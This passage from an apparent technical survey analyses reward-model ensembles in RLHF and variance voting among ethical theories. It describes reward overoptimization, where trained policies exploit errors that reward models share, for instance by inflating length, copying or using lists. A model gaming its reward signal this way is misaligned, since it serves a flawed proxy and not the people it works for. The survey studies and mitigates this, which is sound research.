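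The table compares these choices for an ensemble of five. At the start, every member has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the average correlation is 0.9.

| Change during training | Disagreement, statistics from the starting policy | Disagreement, statistics from the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Every standard deviation rises to 1.73 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| One member's mean rises by 1 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
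| The average correlation falls to 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Each of the three changes triples the disagreement measured with fixed statistics. Only the fall in correlation still increases the disagreement measured with statistics from the current policy.

Coste and colleagues observed an increase of this size. In PPO runs with clean labels, the variance across members nearly tripled under mean optimization but rose only a little under the variance penalty. With noisy labels, the variance started much higher, then grew by a factor of about 2.5 under mean optimization and by about 20% with a penalty of λ = 0.1. They suggest that mean optimization exploited members that overestimated the reward, and that the penalty prevented this. The variance alone isn't enough to confirm that explanation, because it would increase in the same way if the scores generally spread out.

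If the explanation is right, standardizing on current responses could hide the problem. Once most of the policy's responses exploit the same member, subtracting that member's inflated average removes the disagreement that the inflation caused. Statistics from the starting policy, like those Ziegler and colleagues used for a single reward model, would preserve that disagreement.

Standardizing within small groups, as GRPO does, also magnifies noise when the responses to a prompt are almost identical. If the members' noise is uncorrelated, the average disagreement among five members is then 0.8, ten times the starting value in the table. The penalty would be largest on prompts where the choice of response hardly matters.

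### Cheaper ways to estimate uncertainty

Five full reward models take up a lot of memory during PPO. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) let three members share one large network. Each member adds its own final layer and a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the shared network. The researchers subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation of the members' scores from their mean, which avoids the scale problem of the variance penalty. They used a 7-billion-parameter policy and repeated the PPO runs five times. Ensembles did better than a single reward model, but the penalized score did about as well as the plain mean.

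AdvPO, from Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, needs only one reward model. The model turns a response into a list of numbers e, called an embedding, and its final layer multiplies these numbers by weights to get the score. The uncertainty is

b × √(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where M summarizes the embeddings of the training responses and b sets how far the true weights might lie from the learned ones. The result is small for responses like those in the training data and large for unfamiliar ones.

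AdvPO looks for the single set of final-layer weights, within the range allowed by b, that gives the policy's responses the lowest average score, rather than subtracting this amount from each response separately. Suppose that a weight could be off by 0.5 in either direction, and that raising it by any amount raises response A's score and lowers response B's by that same amount. Penalizing each response separately lowers both scores by 0.5, although no single value of the weight could make both scores too high. If a policy gives A and B equally often, the errors cancel in the average, so AdvPO deducts nothing. Its developers report that it reduced overoptimization on dialogue and summarization data and led to better responses in evaluations that involved people.

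Scale has the opposite effect here. If the final layer's weights double while b stays the same, the scores double but the uncertainty does not change, so the penalty has half as much influence.

More recent work also looks for alternatives to full ensembles. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates uncertainty either from an ensemble or by prompting a language model, and includes it in policy optimization. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* argues that ensembles take too many resources for large models, and trains a single reward model to predict several quantiles of the reward. The median is the score, and the width of the interval between quantiles measures the uncertainty. Like a standard deviation, this width is in the same units as the score, so it doubles when the scores double.

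Afrin and Shihab compared several ways of combining five reward models and other automated judges on grade-school mathematics problems. For each problem, a 360-million-parameter language model wrote 32 answers, and the ensemble picked one. With an uncertainty penalty, the ensemble picked a correct answer on 13 of 120 test problems, compared with 12 for the plain mean and 9 for the best single judge. A perfect selector would have picked a correct answer on 44. No method was reliably better than the mean.

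This result agrees with those for low-rank ensembles, where the penalty also improved little on averaging, and with most of the best-of-n results of Coste and colleagues. The main evidence for a penalty comes from their PPO runs, in which the policy had thousands of training steps to exploit the members' errors. Afrin and Shihab's test involved no such training, and their generator solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so it provides little evidence about reinforcement learning with larger models.

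## Ensemble members with different offsets and shared errors

Two reward models can predict exactly the same preferences and still score a response differently, because preference data don't determine either model's zero point. A disagreement penalty counts this difference as disagreement about the response. The penalty can also miss a real error, because all members of an ensemble may overrate the same bad response and give it similar scores. Standardizing the scores can remove differences in zero point, but it cannot reveal errors that all members share.

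### The offset that preferences leave open

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability. For a prompt x, the probability that a person prefers response y₂ to response y₁ is

1/(1 + exp(−(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))).

A lead of 1 point predicts that 73% of people will prefer the higher-scoring response. Now add an offset C(x), which depends on the prompt but not on the response, to every score. The difference becomes

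(r(x, y₂) + C(x)) − (r(x, y₁) + C(x)) = r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁),

so the predictions stay the same and the training loss gives no reason to prefer one C(x) to another. *Poolwise* (2026) adds that the offset also leaves the accuracy on pairs and the ranking of responses within a prompt unchanged, so the usual tests of a reward model do not detect it.

A single reward model's offset doesn't affect the policy's choice between responses to the same prompt. In an ensemble, however, each member can have a different offset on each prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write that the median and minimum of the members' scores are then "meaningless". Suppose that three members have offsets of 0, 10 and 20 on some prompt, and that their scores otherwise vary by only a few points. The minimum is always the score from the member with offset 0, and the median is always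 the score from the one with offset 10. Each rule therefore uses only one reward model's score, and on the next prompt it may use a different model's. The mean avoids this problem because the offsets shift it by the same amount for every response to the prompt.

### Three responses and two reward models

Model A scores three responses 1, 2 and 3, and model B scores them 3, 2 and 1. Adding 5 to all of B's scores does not change its preferences.

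| Response | A | B | Lowest score | Mean − 0.5 × variance | B + 5 | Lowest score with B + 5 | Mean − 0.5 × variance with B + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 8 | 1 | −1.63 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 3.38 |

With the original scores, both rules choose response 2, the compromise. After the shift, both choose response 3, which A scores highest and B scores lowest. The lowest score now always comes from A, so B's scores don't affect the choice.

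The variance penalty treats B even worse. With two members, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap between their scores. If c is the constant added to B, the variance is

(B − A + c)²/4 = (B − A)²/4 + c(B − A)/2 + c²/4.

The last term is the same for every response. Multiplying the middle term by the penalty coefficient λ and subtracting it from the mean gives A a weight of (1 + λc)/2 and B a weight of (1 − λc)/2. With λ = 0.5 and c = 5, these weights are 1.75 and −0.75, so apart from the effect of the remaining term in (B − A)², a higher score from B lowers the ensemble's score. Subtracting half the standard deviation instead solved the problem of scale in the previous section, but it doesn't help here, because the top-scoring response still changes from response 2 to response 3 after the shift.

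Afrin and Shihab split the average disagreement into two parts, one from the members' offsets and one from errors that vary between responses. In the example, the offset adds 6.25 to the average variance over the three responses, raising it from 0.67 to 6.92.

The size of the offsets in real ensembles is less clear. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports that when ten reward models scored the same response, the median variance of their scores was above 3.81 on every dataset. Offsets could explain much of this variance but not all of it, because they cancel in the difference between the scores of an accepted and a rejected response, and *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* finds that the variance of these differences is also substantial. If there were no offsets and the errors on the two responses were unrelated and equally large, the variance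 of the difference would be twice the variance of a single score, so a smaller ratio would suggest offsets.

### Regularizing, centering and standardizing

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the offset during training. For each pair of responses, y⁺ preferred and y⁻ rejected, they add a regularizer, a term that pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero. Training then maximizes the average of

ln p(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) − η(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

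with η = 0.01. (The paper prints a plus sign before η, but maximizing that expression would push the sums away from zero.) Suppose that a reward model scores a pair 8 and 6. The sum is 14, so the penalty is 196η. Scores of 1 and −1 predict the same preference with no penalty, so training can remove the offset without changing what the model has learned about the pair.

A model trained this way can score a single response without other responses as input. But the regularizer acts only on the training pairs, so the members' offsets may still differ on unfamiliar prompts. Reward models that learn from labels on individual responses, such as factuality judgments, don't need the regularizer, because each label fixes a score and not just a difference between scores.

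After training, centering removes the offset exactly by subtracting each member's mean score over the candidate responses to the prompt. In the example, A's scores become −1, 0 and 1, and B's become 1, 0 and −1, whatever B's offset. Both rules choose response 2 again. However, centering needs several candidates per prompt, and the result depends on which ones they are. If a fourth response scores 10 from A and 2 from B, A's mean rises from 2 to 4 while B's stays at 2. The lower of the two centered scores is then −3, −2 and −1 for the original three responses, so response 3 now ranks above response 2 even though their raw scores are unchanged.

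The mean has to come from the same prompt. Afrin and Shihab point out that calibrating each member once on a separate sample does not automatically remove offsets that vary between prompts. The offsets also distort the standard deviation. *Poolwise* shows that the share of a reward model's variance that lies between prompts can take any value from 0 to just under 1, depending on C(x). If scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt and the offsets have a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, the overall standard deviation is √5, or 2.24. Dividing by it shrinks the differences between responses to 45% of their size. Another member with the same preferences but a constant offset would keep those differences at full size, and so would have more than twice the influence on the average.

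*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) picks one response from a fixed pool of candidates, without retraining the language model. Each reward model scores several reworded versions of every candidate. For each prompt, DARC standardizes each reward model's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, both computed over all versions of all candidates. It lowers the value of candidates whose scores change a lot with the wording, then combines the reward models with a soft minimum, which lies between their average and their lowest value. Dividing by the standard deviation makes sense in the main test because its three reward models came from different developers and had different scales.

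As in GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies trivial differences. Suppose A scores three almost equally good candidates 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02, while B scores them 2.02, 2.01 and 2.00. With one score per candidate, standardizing turns these into −1, 0 and 1 for A and 1, 0 and −1 for B, just as if the scores had been 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1. The variance between the members on the first and third candidates is 0.0001 after centering and 1 after standardizing. If A instead scores the candidates 1, 2 and 3 while B's scores stay the same, A's scores determine the combined ranking after centering, but after standardizing, B's differences of 0.01 cancel A's differences of 1.

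The reworded versions reduce this effect in DARC. If rewording typically moves a reward model's score by 0.1, the standard deviation is at least about 0.1, and a gap of 0.01 between candidates becomes about 0.1 rather than 1. But the division also magnifies the reward model's sensitivity to wording, so on such a prompt small differences in sensitivity can determine which candidate is chosen. DARC's formula sets no lower limit on the divisor.

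With three reward models, basic DARC did better than picking the highest mean in 278 comparisons, tied in 173 and did worse in 49. The same three models both chose and judged the responses, so the result shows a better compromise between the models but not necessarily better responses.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Controlling the offsets let Eisenstein and colleagues test whether more varied members make a better ensemble. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models at each size differed only in random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant, and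 writing news summaries consistent with their source.

The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, they predicted 71.4% of human choices between Reddit summaries on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when the models scored 64 summaries, two with the same pretraining gave the same summary the highest score only 43% of the time, and two with different pretraining did so 26% of the time.

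Each model also overrated the summaries it picked. The best of 64 summaries scored 2.88 on average under the model that chose it, 2.63 under models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 under models with different pretraining. A randomly chosen summary scored 0.67. So about a quarter of the apparent gain over a random summary disappeared under a differently pretrained model, but only about a tenth under one with the same pretraining. Models that share pretraining share many errors, as Gleave and Irving had suspected.

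Eisenstein and colleagues built each ensemble from five 3-billion-parameter reward models that differed either in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed. The table shows how often the chosen response beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger reward model trained on the same kind of data.

| Rule | Reddit, fine-tuning seeds | Reddit, pretraining seeds | Assistant, fine-tuning seeds | Assistant, pretraining seeds |
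|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean − standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Lowest score | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

A single reward model reached 85.3% on Reddit and 77.9% on the assistant task. The plain mean did best in every column, though at the smallest size the more cautious rules did slightly better on Reddit. Both preference tasks used the regularizer, so these results don't show how badly the median and the lowest score would do with uncontrolled offsets.

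The ensembles differed more in reinforcement learning. The next table gives the larger reward model's average score for assistant policies trained on the smallest reward models.

| KL coefficient | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
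| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

At a coefficient of 0.1, the three averages hardly differ. At 0.025, where the KL penalty was weakest, quality collapsed with a single model and with members that shared their pretraining, but it fell much less with differently pretrained members. Penalizing disagreement made the differently pretrained ensemble worse, while Coste and colleagues found that a variance penalty helped under PPO. A penalty may help more when members share a pretrained network, as theirs did. At 0.025, subtracting the standard deviation raised the score of the ensemble with shared pretraining from 0.04 to 0.24. The effect is small, and the two experiments differ in their labels, models and form of penalty.

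### Errors that every member shares

Even ensemble members that were pretrained differently shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for the ways the trained policies had changed most, then checked whether policies trained on the individual members had changed in the same way.

- On the assistant task, about half the answers became lists, for the ensemble and for three of its members. In the preference data, about 8% of answers were lists, and they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers.
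- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled. People had shown a slight preference for longer summaries and for copying, and training exaggerated both.
- The news summaries, trained for factual consistency, became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary that says little has few chances to contradict its source.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves into regions far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. The models then disagree little where their scores are least reliable.

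No rescaling can fix this. Afrin and Shihab prove it by writing each member's score, apart from its offset, as true quality plus an error. Take any function h of the response that averages zero over the candidates, such as a bonus for length. Now raise the true quality by h and lower every member's error by h:

(quality + h) + (error − h) = quality + error.

The scores are identical in both cases, although the members are right to score long summaries higher in one and all overrate them in the other. Centering, standardizing and measuring the variance all use only these scores, so they give the same results in both cases.

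For instance, suppose all five members score a short summary 1 and a long one 2. The variance across members is zero for both summaries. After standardization, every member's score is −0.71 for the short summary and 0.71 for the long one. The long summary ranks higher under the mean, the median, the lowest score or any disagreement penalty, even if every reader would prefer the short one.

Detecting an error that all members share takes evidence from outside the ensemble, such as new human judgments. A stronger reward model can help, but it may have the same faults. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen the preference data, as a judge. They measured more overoptimization with PaLM 2 than with the larger T5 reward model. A noisy judge can also produce false alarms, because its own mistakes look like shared errors in the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab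 show that two judges with independent errors would solve this problem, but the two they tried had a rank correlation of −0.21 on responses to open-ended prompts.

### Mixing model families

Newer work tests ensembles whose members differ by more than a random seed. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (January 2026) trains a language model on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. Its reward averages the verdicts of four evaluators, one each from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The Qwen evaluator was the model being trained, and the three fixed evaluators did not prevent the decline.

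Studies of language models used as judges measure how many errors they share. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of their errors as much as averaging

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. As k grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and goes no higher. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for the accuracy of a combined reward.

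The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared small open-weight judges with leading commercial models on 400 pairs of responses.

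| Judges | Number | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six commercial and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three models from different companies made fewer errors than the others, but they shared more of them. At a correlation of 0.56, even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The panel that mixed commercial and open-weight models gave the most independent evidence, but it was slightly less accurate on these pairs than the three commercial models. On 300 pairs about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

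Changing only the random seed added little here too. Two copies of a Qwen judge that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and including the second copy added the equivalent of only 0.11 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues tested the judges on fixed pairs, without training a policy against them. Such training would favor outputs that exploit the judges' shared mistakes, so these figures may overstate the protection that a varied ensemble gives.

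## An agent that gives several ethical theories an equal say

The members of a reward-model ensemble all estimate the same quantity, so a developer can check them against human judgments. Ethical theories disagree about what makes an action good, and there is no agreed unit for comparing their scores. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) train agents that act on several theories at once, and they divide each theory's scores by their spread. Meta whitened Llama 2's reward for stability and to balance it against a penalty, whereas Ecoffet and Lehman explicitly argue for standardizing on the grounds that each theory deserves a certain amount of influence.

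### Credence and Proportional Say

An action's rightness depends on its effect on everyone's well-being in utilitarian theories and on rules in deontological ones, many of which hold that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. A person's credence in a theory is the probability she assigns to it being correct, and her credences add up to 1. Ecoffet and Lehman represent theory i by a function Wᵢ that, much like a reward, scores each action in each state. The obvious objective is then the sum of CᵢWᵢ over all the theories, where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i.

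The credence-weighted sum of the theories' scores depends on arbitrary units. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for X people, and the agent can switch it to a track where it will hit one person. Utilitarianism scores switching −1 and doing nothing −X. Deontology scores switching −1 and doing nothing 0. If X is 5 and the credences are equal, switching wins. Multiplying deontology's scores by 10 expresses the same preferences, but doing nothing then wins.

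Ecoffet and Lehman therefore adopt a principle of Proportional Say: a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the scale of its scores. In their formal version, every theory gets the same voting budget and pays the same price for votes, and its votes are then multiplied by its credence. Variance voting is one way to meet this principle. The agent takes the action a with the highest value of

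Σᵢ Cᵢ(Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))/σᵢ,

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future score that theory i assigns to taking action a in state s, μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ over the actions in that state, and σᵢ is a measure of spread.

### Why variance rather than range

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) makes the philosophical case for normalizing by variance. Its premise, called equal say, is that theories with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions. The philosopher Ted Lockhart had proposed giving every theory the same range, so that each theory gives its best option the same score and its worst option the same score. Like human-normalized Atari scores, this fixes the scale with two anchors and ignores everything between them.

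Suppose there are 100 options. An absolutist theory scores half of them 0 and half 1. A second theory scores one option 0, one option 1 and the other 98 about 0.5. Both sets of scores have a range of 1, but their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.07. The second theory has almost no influence on the choice between most pairs of options, while the absolutist theory's scores differ by a full point for about half of the pairs. Dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation makes the second theory's differences about seven times larger relative to the absolutist theory's.

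In a more dramatic example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, Sophie has 1% credence in a theory that forbids lying absolutely and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Scaling both theories to the same range makes one lie as bad under the first as that outcome is under the second, so she is forbidden to lie to a murderer even to save her family.

The paper also offers two general arguments. The first starts from a uniform theory, which scores all options the same and so never affects a decision. With n options, any theory is a point in n-dimensional space, and the paper measures a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest uniform theory. That uniform theory gives every option the original theory's mean score m, so the distance is √(Σ(pⱼ − m)²), where pⱼ is the original theory's score for option j. This is √n times the standard deviation.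 (The paper's proof leaves out the √n, which is harmless because it is the same for every theory.) The result depends on using straight-line distance, which the paper concedes is not obviously right. If distance is the largest difference on any single option, the same argument supports using the range instead of the standard deviation.

The second argument asks how much a theory gains, by its own scores, from a tiny increase in its credence.

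1. The extra credence reverses a choice between two options only if they were almost tied. From a position of ignorance about the other theories, the chance of this is proportional to the difference between the two options' scores.
2. The theory's gain from the reversal is that same difference.
3. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the squared difference. Averaged over all pairs of options, the squared difference is twice the variance.

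Theories with equal variances therefore gain equally. If only the chance of a reversal mattered, the argument would instead support equalizing the average absolute difference between options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively choose variance because it is the only measure both arguments can support. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about an earlier stage of the same collaboration, is less confident and says the work failed in a certain sense.

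### Which options count

Computing a variance requires a set of options. A narrow method uses the options available in the current decision, and a broad method uses the options from every decision the agent might face.

Narrow methods ignore stakes when there are only two options. Each theory's z-scores are then 1 and −1, whether it sees a trivial difference or a catastrophe, so the option with more total credence behind it wins. This can produce cycles, as in an example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues:

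| Option | Theory R, credence 40% | Theory S, credence 30% | Theory T, credence 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

B beats A with 70% of the credence, C beats B with 70%, and A beats C with 60%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer a broad method, which averages the variance over all the sets of options a person might face, weighted by her fundamental prior (the probabilities she would assign before any evidence).

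In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) favor narrow methods, though they say they are not confident. One practical reason they give is that to use a broad method, a person has to know where an option falls among all conceivable options, and hardly anyone does.

Either method also requires deciding what counts as one option. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which two theories score four options 18, 16, 6, 0 and 10, 4, 4, 22. Both variances are 54. If the last option is really two equivalent ones, such as flicking a switch to the left or to the right, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory loses influence relative to the first. They propose giving each option a weight and splitting that weight when the option is split. This works if someone can justify the weights, but Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, doubts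 that anyone can. He asks why a person's choice today should depend on the priors she once had. He adds that the weights don't help when a situation gains a genuine duplicate of an option, because the two together then weigh more than the original did.

Ecoffet and Lehman's agent moves on a grid and always has four moves, which they weight equally when computing the variance. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. In a corner, two of the four moves do this, so staying put counts twice. This double weight results from how the controls work and has no ethical basis.

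### Can anyone be unfair to a theory?

The main objection to equal say, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss themselves, is that we owe fairness to people, not to theories. If a theory implies that little is at stake, an agent should represent its stakes as low, even if the theory then rarely affects a decision.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that equal say can still guide decisions, for instance by limiting fanaticism, though they disagree among themselves about whether it has any bearing on how theories really compare. Suppose someone has 99.9999% credence in utilitarianism and 0.0001% in a theory on which only saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives could justify a lie. If the theories are instead scaled so that both value a life equally, she should not lie even to save billions of people. MacAskill and colleagues add that when two theories have no common unit, it makes no sense to say that one has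 higher stakes in general, so giving them equal say cannot hide a real difference.

This second reply works only if the theories have no common unit. Ecoffet and Lehman assume this, but they mention that a common scale might exist and merely be hard to find. If it does exist, researchers might be able to infer it from people's judgments about particular cases. Dividing by the standard deviation would then discard real information about stakes, just as it does when one quality score varies more than another because the translations really differ more in that quality.

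### Variance over which states?

Philosophers usually write about a single choice between complete outcomes. A reinforcement learning agent takes many small steps, and each one affects which choices it faces later. Ecoffet and Lehman had to decide what to take the variance of, and they chose

σᵢ² = average over states s of [average over actions a of (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))²],

where the states are those the agent encounters under its current policy. A theory can therefore have a strong preference in one state and a weak one in another, and only its average spread is fixed.

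Ecoffet and Lehman derive this formula from a second method, Nash voting, in which each theory is a player with a budget of votes for the whole episode. Each player can vote for or against any action and tries to maximize its own theory's total score. They get variance voting by restricting how the players can vote.

1. A theory's votes must reflect its preferences, so they have the form (Qᵢ(s, a) − βᵢ(s))/αᵢ. The player chooses only αᵢ and βᵢ.
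2. Votes cost their square. Since βᵢ(s) shifts all votes in a state equally and cannot affect the outcome, the player picks the cheapest value, which is the mean μᵢ(s).
3. The player then makes αᵢ as small as the budget allows, to get the largest votes. With the same budget for everyone, αᵢ comes out as σᵢ.

The derivation assumes that the sequence of states is fixed, which Ecoffet and Lehman call a strong simplification. In their environments, as in most of reinforcement learning, the votes help determine which states come next.

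### Variance-Sarsa

The agent also has to learn the values Qᵢ. Standard Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best next action, but here the best action differs between theories. In one gridworld, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, but it has to lie to a guard first. Under Q-learning, utilitarianism votes for the lie because its values assume that the push will follow. But utilitarianism often loses the next vote, so the agent lies without saving anyone, which neither theory recommends.

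Variance-Sarsa, Ecoffet and Lehman's algorithm, trains each Qᵢ towards

Wᵢ(s, a, s′) + γᵢQᵢ(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state, γᵢ is the discount factor and a′ is the action that the combined policy actually takes there. Trained this way, the agent almost never told a pointless lie, and they attribute the exceptions to unstable training.

If the σᵢ stay constant, the means don't affect which action the agent chooses, and it maximizes Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ with wᵢ = Cᵢ/σᵢ. Ecoffet and Lehman cite an earlier proof that this is equivalent to ordinary Sarsa on the single reward Σᵢ wᵢWᵢ. In this case, variance voting is a weighted sum of rewards. It uses the exchange rate from the first section, and the credences serve as the developer's weights.

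Variance-Sarsa therefore converges if the variances converge. They did in the experiments, but this is not guaranteed, because the policy determines which states the agent visits, the states determine the variances, and the variances determine the policy. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case with two equally credible theories. In the first state, theory 1 scores the two actions 0 and 100, and theory 2 scores them 100 and 0, so both variances are 2,500. The first action leads to a state where the variances are 4 for theory 1 and 100 for theory 2. An agent that takes it has average variances of 1,252 and 1,300. Theory 1 now has the smaller divisor, so its preference wins the vote and the agent switches to the second action. That action leads to a state where the variances are reversed, so theory 2 wins and the agent switches back, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Ecoffet and Lehman expect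 a policy that randomizes between the two actions to converge, but they did not test one.

### Averaging over states that are out of reach

Gustafsson raises a different problem with sequences. An agent has 50% credence in each of two theories and is about to read an argument that will raise its credence in one of them to 60%. If the argument supports theory 1, the agent will choose between a safe option, worth 4 by both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 by theory 1 and 1 by theory 2. If it supports theory 2, the agent will have the same safe option, but the risky one will be worth 1 by theory 1 and 5 by theory 2.

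If the agent normalizes over the two available options, it follows the theory with 60%, so it takes the risky option either way. If theory 1 is true, the argument will support it 60% of the time, and the expected score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The same holds for theory 2. Always choosing the safe option would have scored 4 under both theories.

Averaging the variance over both situations, as Ecoffet and Lehman do over states, avoids this problem. Each theory has 1 point at stake in one situation and 3 in the other, so their divisors are equal. The agent then compares 0.6 × 1 with 0.4 × 3 and takes the safe option. But Gustafsson rejects a similar rule that normalizes over all the plans available at the start, because it makes the choice in one situation depend on options in another that the agent can no longer reach. He argues that no method can avoid both faults without comparing the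 theories' units.

### Trolley experiments

Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents on small grids, with X drawn between 1 and 10 in each episode, and compared variance voting with Nash voting. They plotted the agent's decision for 300 values of X and 300 divisions of credence between utilitarianism and deontology.

In the basic trolley problem, Nash voting always followed the theory with more credence, regardless of the number of people on the track (X), because both players spend their entire voting budget when there is only one decision. When one budget had to cover two trolley problems, the players saved some votes if X was low in the first, so X began to affect the outcome. Under variance voting, the agent switched the trolley at lower credences in utilitarianism as X grew, even with a single decision.

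A second problem added a compromise:

| Outcome | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| Switch to a track with 2 people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Apart from minor artifacts, Nash voting never chose switching, the compromise option, because neither theory ranks it first. Variance voting chose it when the credences were fairly close, and more often as X rose. In a one-step version where the agent picks an outcome directly, the formula makes switching the best choice at X = 6 for any credence in utilitarianism between about 25% and 80%.

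These experiments illustrate how the methods work but are not evidence about realistic systems. They involve at most three outcomes, and the researchers set the scores by hand and trained each variant once. Training was sometimes unstable, mostly with Nash voting, and in those cases the researchers showed the plot they judged most representative of the equilibrium.

### An option nobody chooses

Suppose theory 1 gives option A a score of 1 and option B a score of 0, theory 2 gives A 0 and B 1, and the agent has equal credence in both theories. Each theory's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the vote is a tie. If we add an option C, which theory 1 scores −10 and theory 2 scores 0, the standard deviations become 4.97 for theory 1 and 0.47 for theory 2.

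| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | z-score, theory 1 | z-score, theory 2 | Credence-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | −0.71 | 0.05 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.41 | 1.01 |
| C | −10 | 0 | −1.41 | −0.71 | −1.06 |

B now wins clearly, although C comes last and neither theory's original scores for A and B have changed. Most of theory 1's fixed amount of spread now separates C from the other two options, which leaves a gap of only 0.2 between A and B. A would win only if the credence in theory 1 exceeded 91%. Normalizing by range has the same fault, because theory 1's range rises from 1 to 11 while theory 2's stays at 1. MO-GRPO would give three responses with these scores the same z-scores, so one terrible response in a group can change which of the others ranks higher.

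Averaging over states weakens the effect but extends it to more states. If C is available in only one of a hundred equally common states, the standard deviations are 0.70 and 0.50. B then wins in all hundred states, including the 99 where C is unavailable.

Ecoffet and Lehman found the same problem in their own method. They added a "doomsday" action to the basic trolley problem, which scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never chose it, but did nothing in many cases where it had previously switched the trolley. In a one-step version with X uniform between 1 and 10, adding doomsday multiplies utilitarianism's standard deviation by 54 and deontology's by 9.

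| People on the track | Credence in utilitarianism needed to switch | With the doomsday option |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 97% |
| 5 | 57% | 89% |
| 10 | 37% | 78% |

The gridworld agent moves square by square, so its exact thresholds will differ. Nash voting gave the same decisions with and without doomsday because the players did not need to use votes against an action that neither supported.

Before computing the variances, an agent could drop any option that every theory ranks below some other option. This would remove both C and doomsday. But as Ecoffet and Lehman point out, a third theory that favours doomsday would bring it back, however little credence that theory has. In the example with A, B and C, a theory with 0.1% credence that favours C and rates A and B equally would break the tie in favour of B.

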